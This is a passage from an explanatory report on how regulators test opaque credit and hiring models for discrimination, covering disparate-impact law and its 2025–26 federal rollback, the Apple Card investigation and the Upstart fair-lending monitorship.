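# How regulators tell a discriminatory model from an opaque but fair one

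## What discrimination law asks of a model, and why opacity does not settle it

Banks, employers, landlords and advertising platforms now leave many decisions about people to statistical models. A credit model takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a score or a yes or no. A hiring model sorts résumés. Many of these models are opaque, meaning that no one outside the company, including the people affected, can see the reasons for a decision. When such a model turns down women more often than men, or Black applicants more often than white ones, a regulator has to work out whether the gap comes from unlawful discrimination or from lawful differences between the applicants.

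Part of the difficulty is that people confuse whether a model can be explained with whether it discriminates. A scorecard that takes ten points off every woman's total is easy to understand and plainly illegal. A model with millions of parameters may treat every applicant lawfully even though its own engineers cannot say why it refused a particular one. American credit law requires lenders to give refused applicants the main reasons for the refusal and separately forbids discrimination, so a lender that explains its refusals badly may still not have discriminated against anyone.

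Opacity makes discrimination harder to find, because an investigator who cannot read a model's rule has to infer it from results. Opacity is weak evidence that a model discriminates, but it is not a defence either. A complaint about a model's effects does not depend on anyone's reasons, so saying that nobody knows why the model produces them is a poor answer.

### Treatment and impact

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, a trait such as race, sex, age or disability that the law forbids as a basis for certain decisions. The scorecard above is an example. Another is a lender's refusal of everyone from certain postcodes because it wants to keep Black borrowers out. The postcode is then a proxy variable, a neutral-looking input that carries information about a protected characteristic.

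This idea is hard to apply to models because there may be no intention to find. A model trained on old loans may learn to give applicants from a certain postcode lower scores, partly because the postcode predicts default and partly because it stands in for race, without anyone wanting or noticing this.

Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule falls harder on a protected group without sufficient justification. (European law calls this indirect discrimination and has its own rules on the burden of proof.) The American doctrine goes back to the 1971 Supreme Court case *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required a high-school diploma and passing marks on general aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements shut out far more Black workers than white ones, and the company could not show that they measured anyone's ability to do the work. The Court held that Title VII of the Civil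 Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on discrimination at work, prohibited these requirements even if the company had not intended to discriminate.

An American impact case usually runs in three steps:

1. The challenger shows a disparity and ties it to a particular practice, such as a cut-off, an input or a whole model. This makes a prima facie case: evidence strong enough that the other side must answer it or lose.
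2. The company justifies the practice by a real business need. A lender would typically show that the disputed input predicts repayment.
3. The challenger can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative, which is another model or rule that serves the same business purpose comparably well with a smaller gap between groups.

In credit, Regulation B, written by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA). Its official commentary used to summarize all this in one sentence: a practice with a disproportionately negative effect could be unlawful, even without intent to discriminate, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with a less disparate effect. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a CFPB final rule, deleted that wording.

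The third step matters a lot for models because developers can usually build many models of about the same accuracy, and these can differ a lot in the gaps they produce. The discussion of the lender Upstart covers how to search for a better model.

### How big a gap counts

The usual measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection or approval rate divided by the rate of the most favoured group. If an employer hires 30% of its white applicants and 21% of its Black applicants, the ratio is 21/30, or 0.70.

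Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio of selection rates below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Analysts also use the rule in lending and housing, where it is only a convention. Ogletree, a law firm for employers, notes that adverse-impact analysis measures outcomes and is not a third theory of discrimination alongside disparate treatment and disparate impact.

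The ratio of two groups' selection rates is a rough tool, and it misleads in predictable ways. If a firm hires three of five men and two of five women, the ratio is 0.67, but one different decision would make the rates equal. If a bank approves 60% of 100,000 men and 55% of 100,000 women, the ratio is 0.92, well above the four-fifths threshold, although chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that size in so many people. The ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. Approval rates of 96% and 92% give a ratio of 0.96, yet the less favoured group is refused twice as often. Careful investigators therefore also look at statistical significance and the raw difference in rates.

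### A gap that disappears, and what its disappearance proves

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a loan, and 600 of the men and 300 of the women have high credit scores. The model approves 80% of high scorers and 30% of low scorers, regardless of sex.

| | High scorers | Approved | Low scorers | Approved | Total approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 480 | 400 | 120 | 600 (60%) |
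| Women | 300 | 240 | 700 | 210 | 450 (45%) |

The impact ratio is 45/60, or 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. With a thousand men and a thousand women, chance is not a plausible explanation. But men and women with the same score are approved at the same rate, 80% for high scorers and 30% for low scorers. The whole 15-point gap comes from the mix of scores. The share of high scorers differs by 30 points, and a high score raises the chance of approval by 50 points, which gives 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.

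A lender would offer as proof of innocence that its model treats men and women with the same score alike. This is good evidence against a charge of disparate treatment, but much weaker evidence against a charge of disparate impact, because it doesn't show that the score itself is fair, which the challenger may dispute.

The same approval table could arise from two different sets of facts. In the first, 95% of high scorers and 75% of low scorers would repay, among women and men alike. The score then predicts risk, and the lender has its business justification. In the second, short credit histories lower the score, and women here have short histories because the household's older accounts were in their husbands' names. Low-scoring women would repay 95% of the time, just like high scorers, while low-scoring men would repay 75% of the time. The score then underestimates how likely 700 women are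 to repay.

Holding the score constant can show that a model doesn't discriminate only if the score is itself a justified input, because controlling for a proxy variable hides any discrimination that works through it. For example, if the score only recorded membership of a men's club, any gap between men and women would disappear, because there would be no high-scoring women to compare with the high-scoring men.

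A regulator needs to know who repaid to tell the two versions apart, but the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The regulator can start with the repayment records of the 210 low-scoring women the model approved, though they may have been safer borrowers than the low-scoring women it refused.

Even if the score meets a business need, it could still fail the legal test because a less discriminatory alternative exists. Suppose the lender adds applicants' records of paying rent, and this moves 200 of the low-scoring women and 50 of the low-scoring men into the high band. With the approval rate in each band unchanged, the lender now approves 550 women (55%) and 625 men (62.5%), and the impact ratio rises to 0.88. If loan losses are no worse, the lender will have trouble defending the older model.

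### Measuring race without asking about it

The example assumes that the analyst knows which applicants are women. Lenders often do not know an applicant's race, because Regulation B generally bars them from asking, on the theory that they cannot misuse information they do not have. Mortgages are the main exception, because federal law requires mortgage lenders to collect this information so that others can check for discrimination. Lenders usually have no record of race for credit cards, car loans and student loans.

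Analysts estimate missing race or ethnicity data with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which uses a person's surname and place of residence. The Census Bureau publishes the share of people with each common surname who belong to each group. It also counts how many members of each group live in each small area. For each group, BISG multiplies the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group by the share of the group's national population that lives in the applicant's neighbourhood. It then divides each product by the sum of the products to get probabilities.

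Here is a case with invented numbers:

| Group | Share of surname holders | Members living in the area, per 100,000 of the group nationally | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 6 | 3.0 | 83% |
| White | 0.40 | 1 | 0.4 | 11% |
| Other | 0.10 | 2 | 0.2 | 6% |

The surname alone gave a 50% probability that the applicant is Black, and adding the address raises it to 83%. For a person with the same surname in an area with figures of 1, 4 and 2, the probability of being Black falls to 22% and the probability of being white rises to 70%. The method assumes that, within each group, surname is unrelated to where people live.

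Analysts then often count each applicant fractionally in each racial group. If the lender refused the first of these two people and approved the second, the estimated Black approval rate is 0.22 divided by (0.83 + 0.22), about 21%, and the white rate is 0.70 divided by (0.11 + 0.70), about 86%. Two applicants are too few to support a conclusion, but the same arithmetic gives usable approval rates for a hundred thousand. It also produces errors, which matter when a case depends on a difference of a few percentage points.

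### The federal retreat

For about fifty years, until 2025 and 2026, federal agencies recognized both disparate treatment and disparate impact as forms of credit discrimination. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, made it federal policy to end disparate-impact liability in every field, as far as the law allows. A president cannot repeal a statute by order, so the practical effect has depended on what each agency does with its regulations and investigations.

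The change is sharpest in credit. The CFPB published its new Regulation B on 22 April 2026, and the rule has been in force since 21 July. It removes the "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact, and states that ECOA does not provide for one. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* says this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken this position. The Bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted its proposal unchanged.

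Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful only if it serves as a proxy that someone designed or applied intending to favour or harm people based on a protected characteristic. Such intent is hard to prove when a model derives its proxies from data, a problem commenters raised about AI-driven credit models. The CFPB replied that disparate-treatment claims still cover proxies and pretexts, that disparate-impact liability may burden AI developers who could otherwise widen access to credit, and that any remaining gap is Congress's choice.

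The Bureau's case rests on the wording of the statute. ECOA forbids a creditor to discriminate against an applicant "on the basis of" race, sex and the other listed traits. In *Inclusive Communities*, a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court looked for language about the results of conduct as well as the state of mind behind it, and found it in the Fair Housing Act ("otherwise make unavailable"). Title VII has a similar phrase ("otherwise adversely affect"), but ECOA has none. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the original Regulation B, took the effects test from congressional committee reports alone, and the Bureau thinks those cannot outweigh the text. The Bureau also raises the constitutional concern that a lender afraid of impact claims may start adjusting its decisions by race to even out the numbers.

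Critics answer that Congress passed ECOA three years after *Griggs* and used a phrase that the Court had used there to describe impact. A 1976 Senate report told courts and agencies that they could consider effects, and cited *Griggs* as a guide. ECOA also bases the size of punitive damages partly on how far a violation was intentional, which would be odd if every violation had to be intentional. The Bureau responds that intention comes in degrees. Court decisions give the critics some support. By the Bureau's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis, that ECOA allows impact claims, though one of those decisions was later vacated on other grounds. Two more have assumed it without deciding. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, contrasts the new reading with 50 years of consistent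 authority from Congress, courts and regulators. State attorneys general had also argued during the comment period that the statute authorizes impact claims (Orrick, 2025).

The Bureau's position is hardest to reconcile with section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. Its wording is close to ECOA's and has no phrase about effects, yet in 2015 the Supreme Court read it to cover disparate impact. The Bureau responds that section 805 also contains an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless unless impact claims existed, and that ECOA has nothing like it. That distinction is real, but the Court explained its reading of section 805(a) so briefly, as the Bureau itself complains, that a judge could fairly decide the ECOA question either way.

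Courts will decide whether the CFPB's new reading of ECOA stands, since the Supreme Court held in 2024 that they, not agencies, have the last word on what a statute means. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* warned lenders that courts might not accept the new reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in federal court in Massachusetts to undo the rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes the suit as the second challenge to the rule.

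The Bureau left open two questions that matter for anyone testing a model. Lenders asked it to confirm that they may keep using statistical methods such as BISG to estimate the demographic make-up of their applicants. It declined, calling the subject too detailed for a regulation. Industry groups asked it to declare that a statistical gap alone can never establish disparate treatment, and it left that question to the courts. Under federal credit law, a gap may therefore still serve as evidence of intent, but how much weight it carries is unsettled.

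### Housing and jobs

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has moved in the same direction but has not finished. In September 2025 it told its staff to prioritize claims of intentional discrimination (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*). On 14 January 2026 it proposed to repeal its Fair Housing Act regulations on disparate impact, including the burden-shifting test it adopted in 2013, and leave the standards to the courts (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations*, 2026). The California Civil Rights Department (2026) objected that state agencies, private plaintiffs and HUD's own staff rely on disparate impact claims to challenge prejudice that is unconscious or well disguised.

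That proposal was still pending when Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and Unfair Discrimination Enforcement* reviewed the federal changes after August 2026. Repeal would matter less in housing than in credit because the Supreme Court's 2015 decision stands whatever HUD does, as Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) emphasizes to housing providers. A mortgage model therefore remains open to a federal impact claim under the Fair Housing Act, while a claim against a credit card or student loan model would have to rest on ECOA, whose wording is disputed.

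In employment, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) cannot remove it. The agency can stop enforcing it, however, and has ended disparate-impact investigations. It also asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's reading of the law was constitutional. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch, answered that it was not, and singled out the Uniform Guidelines. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* gives as the reason that the guidelines pushed employers into racial discrimination to avoid liability for unequal numbers.

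The opinion would change all three steps of an impact case. In the passages that Religion Clause (2026) quotes, employment practices count as job-related from the start unless they are irrational or arbitrary. Plaintiffs must show that the practice itself caused the disparity and produce particular evidence of an available alternative that works equally well. Mondaq notes that the Uniform Guidelines, by contrast, require an employer whose procedure has an adverse impact to carry out a formal validation study. For an opaque hiring model, the opinion would therefore shift the burden of proof on job-relatedness from the employer to the rejected applicant, who cannot see inside the model.

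Former EEOC leaders have criticised the opinion for relying on Justice Antonin Scalia's solo concurrence in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) while ignoring how the majority reconciled disparate treatment with disparate impact, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* tells employers that the opinion does not end disparate impact liability, since private plaintiffs and states can still bring claims. The EEOC's plan to withdraw the Guidelines had reached the White House for review by October 2026, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the official timetable calls for final action in November, effective January 2027, and that other agencies could still apply the Guidelines in their own work.

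Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices parts of consumer finance, stopped pursuing disparate impact claims in August 2026.

### The states that keep the test

State law has become the main public route for disparate impact claims in ordinary consumer credit. In December 2025, New Jersey adopted detailed rules that apply disparate impact to lending, housing and employment. Sheppard Mullin's *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules* describes them as codifying the state's existing case law. The *September White Paper* (2026) from AFSA, a lenders' trade association, lists Illinois and New Jersey among the states that have preserved or strengthened impact liability in lending. New York has reminded lenders that its fair lending law still applies, and a similar effort in Delaware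 stalled. Smith's *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 saying that federal and state civil rights protections remain enforceable and that they will enforce them.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Unless the court accepts that argument, a national lender has to satisfy both systems with one model. The CFPB may not object to a credit card model that produces the table of men and women above, but New Jersey's regulator may still ask the lender to justify the score.

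## Apple Card: New York's regulator clears a credit model

Apple and the bank Goldman Sachs launched the Apple Card in August 2019. Goldman Sachs set the credit policy, made the lending decisions and ran customer service, although advertisements described the card as "created by Apple, not a bank". People applied on their phones and could start using the card within minutes. Millions of people, including hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers, applied in the first few months, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021).

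On 7 November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times that of his wife, Jamie. They filed joint tax returns and lived in a community-property state, where spouses jointly own most of what they acquire during the marriage. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, though they had no separate accounts or assets. Four days later, Jamie Heinemeier Hansson (2019) wrote in *About the Apple Card* that she had held credit in the United States longer than her husband, had never paid late, had no debts and had the higher credit score. When she asked about her limit, the card's representatives told her "It's just the algorithm" and "It's just your credit score."

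Within days Goldman Sachs raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'. It also dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before they could appeal their credit terms. Heinemeier Hansson still got no real explanation, and she attributed her increase to privilege.

The Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks chartered in New York, announced an investigation on 9 November. Its superintendent, Linda Lacewell, told reporters that the state's ban on discrimination covered algorithms too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Apple gets in trouble over the ‘sexism’ of its new Apple Card* (2019).

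Goldman Sachs replied that it did not know applicants' sex or marital status when it made credit decisions. RAND's *Did No One Audit the Apple Card Algorithm?* (2019) called this a weak argument, because a model can discriminate through other inputs. That is right, but the commentary also treated the Hanssons, a couple with the same assets and very different limits, as a tidy audit. One couple is too little evidence for that. A reporter for Fortune (2019) had a limit of $20,000, while her husband got $7,500 with a virtually identical credit score and no debt. Couples in which the wife had the higher limit had little reason to join an angry thread about sexism, so the thread could not show which pattern was more common. Much of the public evidence against the card was personal testimony, as *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) notes. In an interview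 that week with Mak (2019), published as *It’s This Invisible System of Harm*, the mathematician Cathy O'Neil wanted statistical evidence tied to a stated definition of fairness for each protected group. Only the bank, or a regulator with power over it, had the data to produce that evidence.

### What the Department obtained and found

The Department of Financial Services lists four kinds of evidence:

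- several thousand pages of records and written answers from Goldman Sachs and Apple, along with meetings with both companies;
- interviews with witnesses and with applicants who had complained of discrimination;
- the bank's reasons for its decision on each person who had sent the Department a discrimination complaint;
- underwriting data for nearly 400,000 New York applicants, from the card's launch until the first complaints.

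The last item is outcome data, meaning records of real applicants that show the model's inputs and the decision for each one. The Department does not mention running the model or reading its code.

The Department published its conclusions in March 2021. On disparate treatment, it found no policy of giving women lower limits and no evidence that the bank intentionally judged women and men by different standards. To test for disparate impact, its Consumer Examinations Unit, which specializes in statistical analysis of lending, ran a regression on the applicants' data and found no violation of fair lending law. The Department concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. In its public announcement, according to Banking Dive, it said only that such applicants "generally" had similar outcomes.

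### How a regression tests for discrimination

A regression estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a result while holding the others constant. For credit limits, a simple version looks like this:

limit = a + b × woman + c × score + d × income + error

"Woman" equals 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. The computer calculates the values of a, b, c and d that bring the predicted limits as close as possible to the real ones, usually by minimizing the sum of the squared errors. The key number is b, the average difference between a woman's limit and a man's when both have the same score and income. Because approval is a yes-or-no outcome, analysts typically use a variant that predicts its probability.

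Suppose, with invented numbers, that men's limits average $6,000 and women's $5,000. Women's scores average 15 points lower and their incomes $8,000 lower. The regression finds that each point of score adds $40 to the limit and each $1,000 of income adds $50. Scores then account for $600 of the gap and incomes for the other $400, so b is zero. If women's limits had averaged $4,700, b would have been minus $300, and the bank would have had to explain why.

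A result of zero means little without its margin of error. If limits typically differ from the regression's prediction by about $3,000, the margin of error for b is roughly $20 with 400,000 applicants, half of them women, but nearly $600 with 400. In the smaller sample, there could be a serious gap despite a result of zero, so the size of New York's data set is a strength. But even a precise zero is only an average, and a model that gave married women $300 too little and single women $300 too much could produce one.

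The choice of controls matters even more. If a bank's model uses only credit score and income, and no employee can override it, a regression that controls for both in the right form will find no effect of sex. Such a test can still detect staff overrides that disadvantage women, or a hidden input that correlates with sex. But as in the earlier loan example, it cannot show that the inputs it controls for are fair. To test those, an analyst has to leave out any input the lender has not justified and see whether a gap between men and women appears.

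The Department of Financial Services does not say which kind of regression it ran, or whether the outcomes were approvals, limits, interest rates or all of them. It publishes no coefficients, list of control variables or margins of error. It also gives no raw approval rates or average limits for men and women, so an outsider cannot calculate an impact ratio.

The report also does not explain how the regulator identified which applicants were women. Goldman Sachs said it did not collect applicants' sex, so someone had to add it. Analysts often infer sex from first names, which introduces errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong in each direction and the sexes are equally represented, a true gap of $300 shows up as about $240. Errors of that size would not hide a large disparity among 400,000 people, but they would make a small one look smaller.

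### Why spouses can lawfully get different limits

Many complainants believed that couples who share their finances are entitled to the same credit terms, which the Department calls a common misconception. A lender judges each applicant separately, mainly on how that person has handled credit in their own name. Shared bank accounts and a jointly owned house do not create a shared credit history.

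The Department looked at couples who had complained and found that the spouses typically had different credit scores and credit histories. In some couples, only one spouse was named on the mortgage. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card. Someone with a long record of paying different debts on time can get a higher limit than someone with a short record and no missed payments. Spouses' incomes can differ too. The Apple Card application asked for all sources of income, including a spouse's, but lenders may choose whether to count money that belongs to someone else.

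Apple Card's rules made these differences more visible. Many couples share a credit card by making one spouse an authorized user, who can spend on the account without a credit check and generally without legal responsibility for the debt. Apple Card did not allow authorized users at the time, so spouses who both wanted the card had to apply separately. Lenders may give less weight to an authorized user's history, so a spouse who had relied on the other's accounts for years could look almost new to credit.

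The Department does not explain Jamie Heinemeier Hansson's particular limit. Her higher credit score does not prove that the bank made a mistake, because scoring companies and lenders each have their own scores, which can vary considerably for the same person.

These explanations address the charge that the bank treated wives differently because they were women, but they do less to address a charge of disparate impact. If husbands more often hold the mortgage and wives are more often authorized users, a model that rewards independent credit history will favour men, even though each decision has an ordinary explanation. Hansson's complaint was similar. He told Bloomberg, in a remark Banking Dive repeats, that he was alleging a discriminatory outcome without discriminatory intent.

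### Explaining a decision to the regulator and to the customer

At the request of New York's Department of Financial Services, Goldman Sachs explained its decision on every person who had sent in a discrimination complaint. The bank cited factors such as credit score, debt, income, missed payments and how much of their available credit people were using. The Department found that these decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy and that none of the factors was unlawful.

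The law was part of the reason customers had heard only that the algorithm was responsible. As the Department describes the rules, a lender has to give reasons when it refuses credit, but not when it approves an applicant for a disappointing amount. A woman with a small limit could therefore have less right to an explanation than a woman who was refused a card. The other reason was poor preparation. When a regulator asked, the bank could retrace a decision using the application, the credit report and its own policy, but it had not given customer service a way to do the same. The Department found that internal deadlines and pressure to launch on a particular date had made matters worse.

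The model was thus less opaque than it appeared to customers. But the bank's explanations named the factors behind a low limit without showing how much each one counted, and one of those factors, the credit score, came from another company's formula. The bank also gave these explanations after the fact, to an agency that was investigating it. They support the claim that the bank followed its policy, but they cannot show that the policy was fair to women as a group.

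Apple later added a page to its website describing the data behind credit decisions. In June 2020 the companies launched Path to Apple Card, which gives some rejected applicants steps towards approval. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The programme did not help people in Heinemeier Hansson's position, who had a card and wanted to know why the limit was low.

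Customer service remained a problem. The CFPB later ordered Apple to pay a $25 million penalty and Goldman Sachs to pay a $45 million penalty plus at least $19.8 million in redress. These penalties did not concern discrimination. *Prepared Remarks of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra* describes long waits for refunds on disputed charges and interest on purchases that customers had believed were interest-free.

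### How well the evidence supports the clearance

The evidence strongly supports the clearance on disparate treatment. The Department had records of almost 400,000 decisions, while the public had only a few dozen stories. The documents, interviews, individual explanations and regression all supported the Department's conclusion. The unit that did the analysis regularly examines the state's banks and had found improper practices at other lenders in the previous year. Lacewell had also shown little sympathy for the bank's defence when the inquiry opened, so it is hard to argue that the agency set out to exonerate Goldman Sachs.

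*Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* reports that Twitter users kept posting about unequal credit limits and blaming the algorithm after the regulator's report. These later posts add little evidence, for the same reason that the earlier ones did not settle whether the model discriminated.

The finding on disparate impact is harder to assess. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, studied 15 American enforcement actions and judged regression sufficient for the Apple Card's "relatively straightforward lending decisions". They write that it allowed investigators to determine that the lending policy and the model would not produce disparate impacts. The Department said only that its regression had not borne out any violations and, separately, that the bank had a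 programme in place to prevent disparate impacts. The programme is a good sign, but its existence doesn't show that the model passed a test for them.

The best reason for caution is the Department's own warning that income, assets and credit history often reflect past discrimination, so a lender that considers nothing else can still perpetuate it. Payday lenders, for example, rarely report repaid loans, but unpaid ones often end up on credit reports. Lenders also test new models on old lending data, which may contain the bias of earlier products. If the regression held inputs such as income and credit history constant, it would have missed any disparity that arose through them. Publishing the coefficient on sex, its margin of error and the list of controls would have let outsiders judge this without revealing the bank's formula.

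Besides reviewing past decisions, a regulator could test the model itself. *Big Data and Discrimination*, a law review article on automated credit pricing, points out that an automated rule can price the same applicants again. It proposes that regulators test such rules before lenders use them, in a way that allows comparisons between lenders. In New York's case, that could have meant running Goldman Sachs's model and a competitor's on the same applicants and comparing the gaps between men and women.

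The Department also does not report searching for a less discriminatory alternative. A regulator that finds no disparity needs neither a business justification nor a better model, so it had a reason to stop. But that reasoning works only if the relevant disparity is the one left after the controls. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) uses regression to test credit scores for racial disparities, and it states explicitly that this method covers only the first step of a disparate impact case.

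The closest thing to an alternative model in the report is a trial that Goldman Sachs ran after the launch. The bank offered some applicants with little or no credit history a second chance if they let Apple share their past device purchases and the payment methods on file. Successful applicants got a credit limit of at most $2,500. The bank ended the trial because the data did not make its decisions more accurate. The Department found no violations in the trial but did not say whether it helped women.

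The same agency has since asked more of insurers. According to Alston & Bird's (2024) summary of its 2024 guidance, an insurer whose model affects similar customers unequally must look for a less discriminatory alternative, even if it can justify the difference. The insurer must document the search and adopt any alternative that reasonably meets its business needs.

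## Upstart: an outside monitor looks for a less discriminatory lending model

Upstart runs an online lending platform, launched in 2014, that uses a machine-learning model to score applicants for banks and investors. The model uses credit records and information about applicants' education, which Upstart included because it wants to lend to people with short credit histories. In 2017 the CFPB gave the company a no-action letter, a non-binding statement that it did not currently intend to bring a fair lending case over the model. In Upstart's own tests, which the Bureau summarized in 2019 but did not repeat, the model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, with similar gains for every racial and ethnic group. But those tests compared the model with older ways of lending, and a fairer version of it might still have been possible.

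### The test of loan offers

The Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, ran a paired test on Upstart's website. In a paired test, an outsider sends a system two cases that differ, as far as possible, only in a protected characteristic or a proxy for it. The group asked for quotes on a $30,000 loan to refinance student debt for a fictional applicant, changing only his college. The applicant was a 24-year-old man in New York who earned $50,000 as a financial analyst, according to the radio station WSHU (2020).

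The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Educational Redlining* (2020) compared loan costs for graduates of three colleges. Over a five-year loan, a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, would have paid $3,499 more than a graduate of New York University. A graduate of New Mexico State University, which serves many Hispanic students, would have paid $1,724 more.

Upstart disputed the findings. The law firm Relman Colfax, which later monitored the company, described the dispute in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (April 2021), the first of four public reports under that title. The group behind the findings had collected 26 quotes over two and a half months, all using one real person's credit report. Upstart said changes to both the credit report and its model during that time explained about half of the price differences. The group replied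 that any relevant changes in credit score fell outside the period it had used.

Even by Upstart's account, about half of the gap remains, or about $1,750 for the Howard graduate. Upstart's other objection was stronger. Howard's quote was better than about half of the 26, which would be odd if the model penalized colleges for being historically Black. But Upstart sorted about 2,700 schools into eight bands, mainly by their students' average admission-test scores, and more than 95% of historically Black colleges fell in the lower half, so Howard could do better than many other colleges while Black colleges as a group did badly.

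The test gives good evidence that an applicant's college affected the price. But only records of real applicants could show how many Black applicants paid more or were refused, or whether graduates of the lower-ranked colleges repaid less often.

### Who chose the monitor, and what it could see

Upstart changed its model before anyone from outside examined it. It stopped grouping colleges by test scores and used graduates' average incomes instead. It also adjusted the figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to the same minority group. If graduates of one of these colleges earn 10% more than the average for the group, the model treats that college like any other whose graduates earn 10% above average. Relman Colfax tested only the changed model and did not measure the effects of the changes, so the monitorship never established whether the version that prompted the complaint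 was discriminatory.

In December 2020, Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organization, jointly appointed Relman Colfax as the monitor. Upstart agreed to pay the firm up to $1.75 million, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) made the fee independent of the findings. The two advocacy groups promised not to sue Upstart over its platform under federal fair lending law while the agreement lasted. In return, Upstart promised to adopt the monitor's recommendations. If it refused, the groups could withdraw from the agreement and sue over discrimination, but no one could go to court to enforce a recommendation.

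Upstart had to supply loan-level data but could withhold its source code and other technical secrets, except for whatever the monitor judged reasonably necessary for the tests. Relman Colfax brought in the machine-learning firm Sentrana and the statistician Bernard Siskin. The team built a copy of Upstart's core model for its experiments and planned to retrain promising versions inside Upstart's own system to check that the results held.

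The agreement barred the monitor from publishing Upstart's specific test results, so the public knows which groups fell below a threshold but not how far below.

### Measuring the gaps

Upstart supplied the demographic labels it already used for its own tests. Race and ethnicity labels came from BISG, sex labels from first names, and age labels from birth dates.

Upstart's lending process had three stages. The core model predicted each applicant's chance of defaulting and of repaying early, which costs investors interest. A pricing engine turned those predictions into an interest rate. If the rate was higher than any eligible lender would charge, the applicant was refused. Relman Colfax ran applicants through all three stages with the same loan amount and term. It left out people whom every partner bank's rules would have excluded, so that the gaps between groups reflected Upstart's model.

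For approvals, the monitor looked further whenever an impact ratio was below 0.90 and unlikely to be due to chance. The second report (November 2021) justifies this stricter version of the four-fifths rule on the grounds that a lender can build and test alternative models far more easily than an employer can replace a hiring test. For prices, the monitor divided the difference between two groups' average interest rates by the standard deviation of all the rates, and used a threshold of 0.30. If Black borrowers paid 22% on average, white borrowers paid 20% and the standard deviation was 8 points, the result would be 0.25 and the monitor would look no further.

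New York's regulator had compared Apple Card applicants with equivalent credit characteristics. Relman Colfax deliberately did not control for those characteristics, because a different credit score might predict repayment equally well with a smaller gap between groups.

Black applicants' approval ratio was below 0.90 in the first quarter of 2021, and again in later data from 2021 and 2022. Women also had lower approval rates than men, but their ratio stayed above that threshold. Relman Colfax stressed that such a gap does not prove a violation and is not unusual in credit models. Upstart called the racial gap an industry-wide problem caused by decades of racial inequity, according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

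Black, Hispanic and female applicants all faced somewhat higher rates, though none of the differences reached 0.30. The Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse and Offers Guidance* (2024) is therefore too generous when it states that the monitor found no pricing disparities. Prices and approvals are also linked, because a bank with a low maximum rate refuses people whom another bank would accept and charge more. The monitor's second report used a bank with a high maximum, so banks with lower maximums might have larger approval gaps.

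### Checking the inputs

The next step in an impact case is to ask whether the model serves a business need. Relman Colfax assumed that Upstart's model did, because predicting default and early repayment is a plausible need, and did not require Upstart to prove it. Relman Colfax looked for inputs that were useful only because they stood in for race, sex or age, but did not separately check that each input predicted default.

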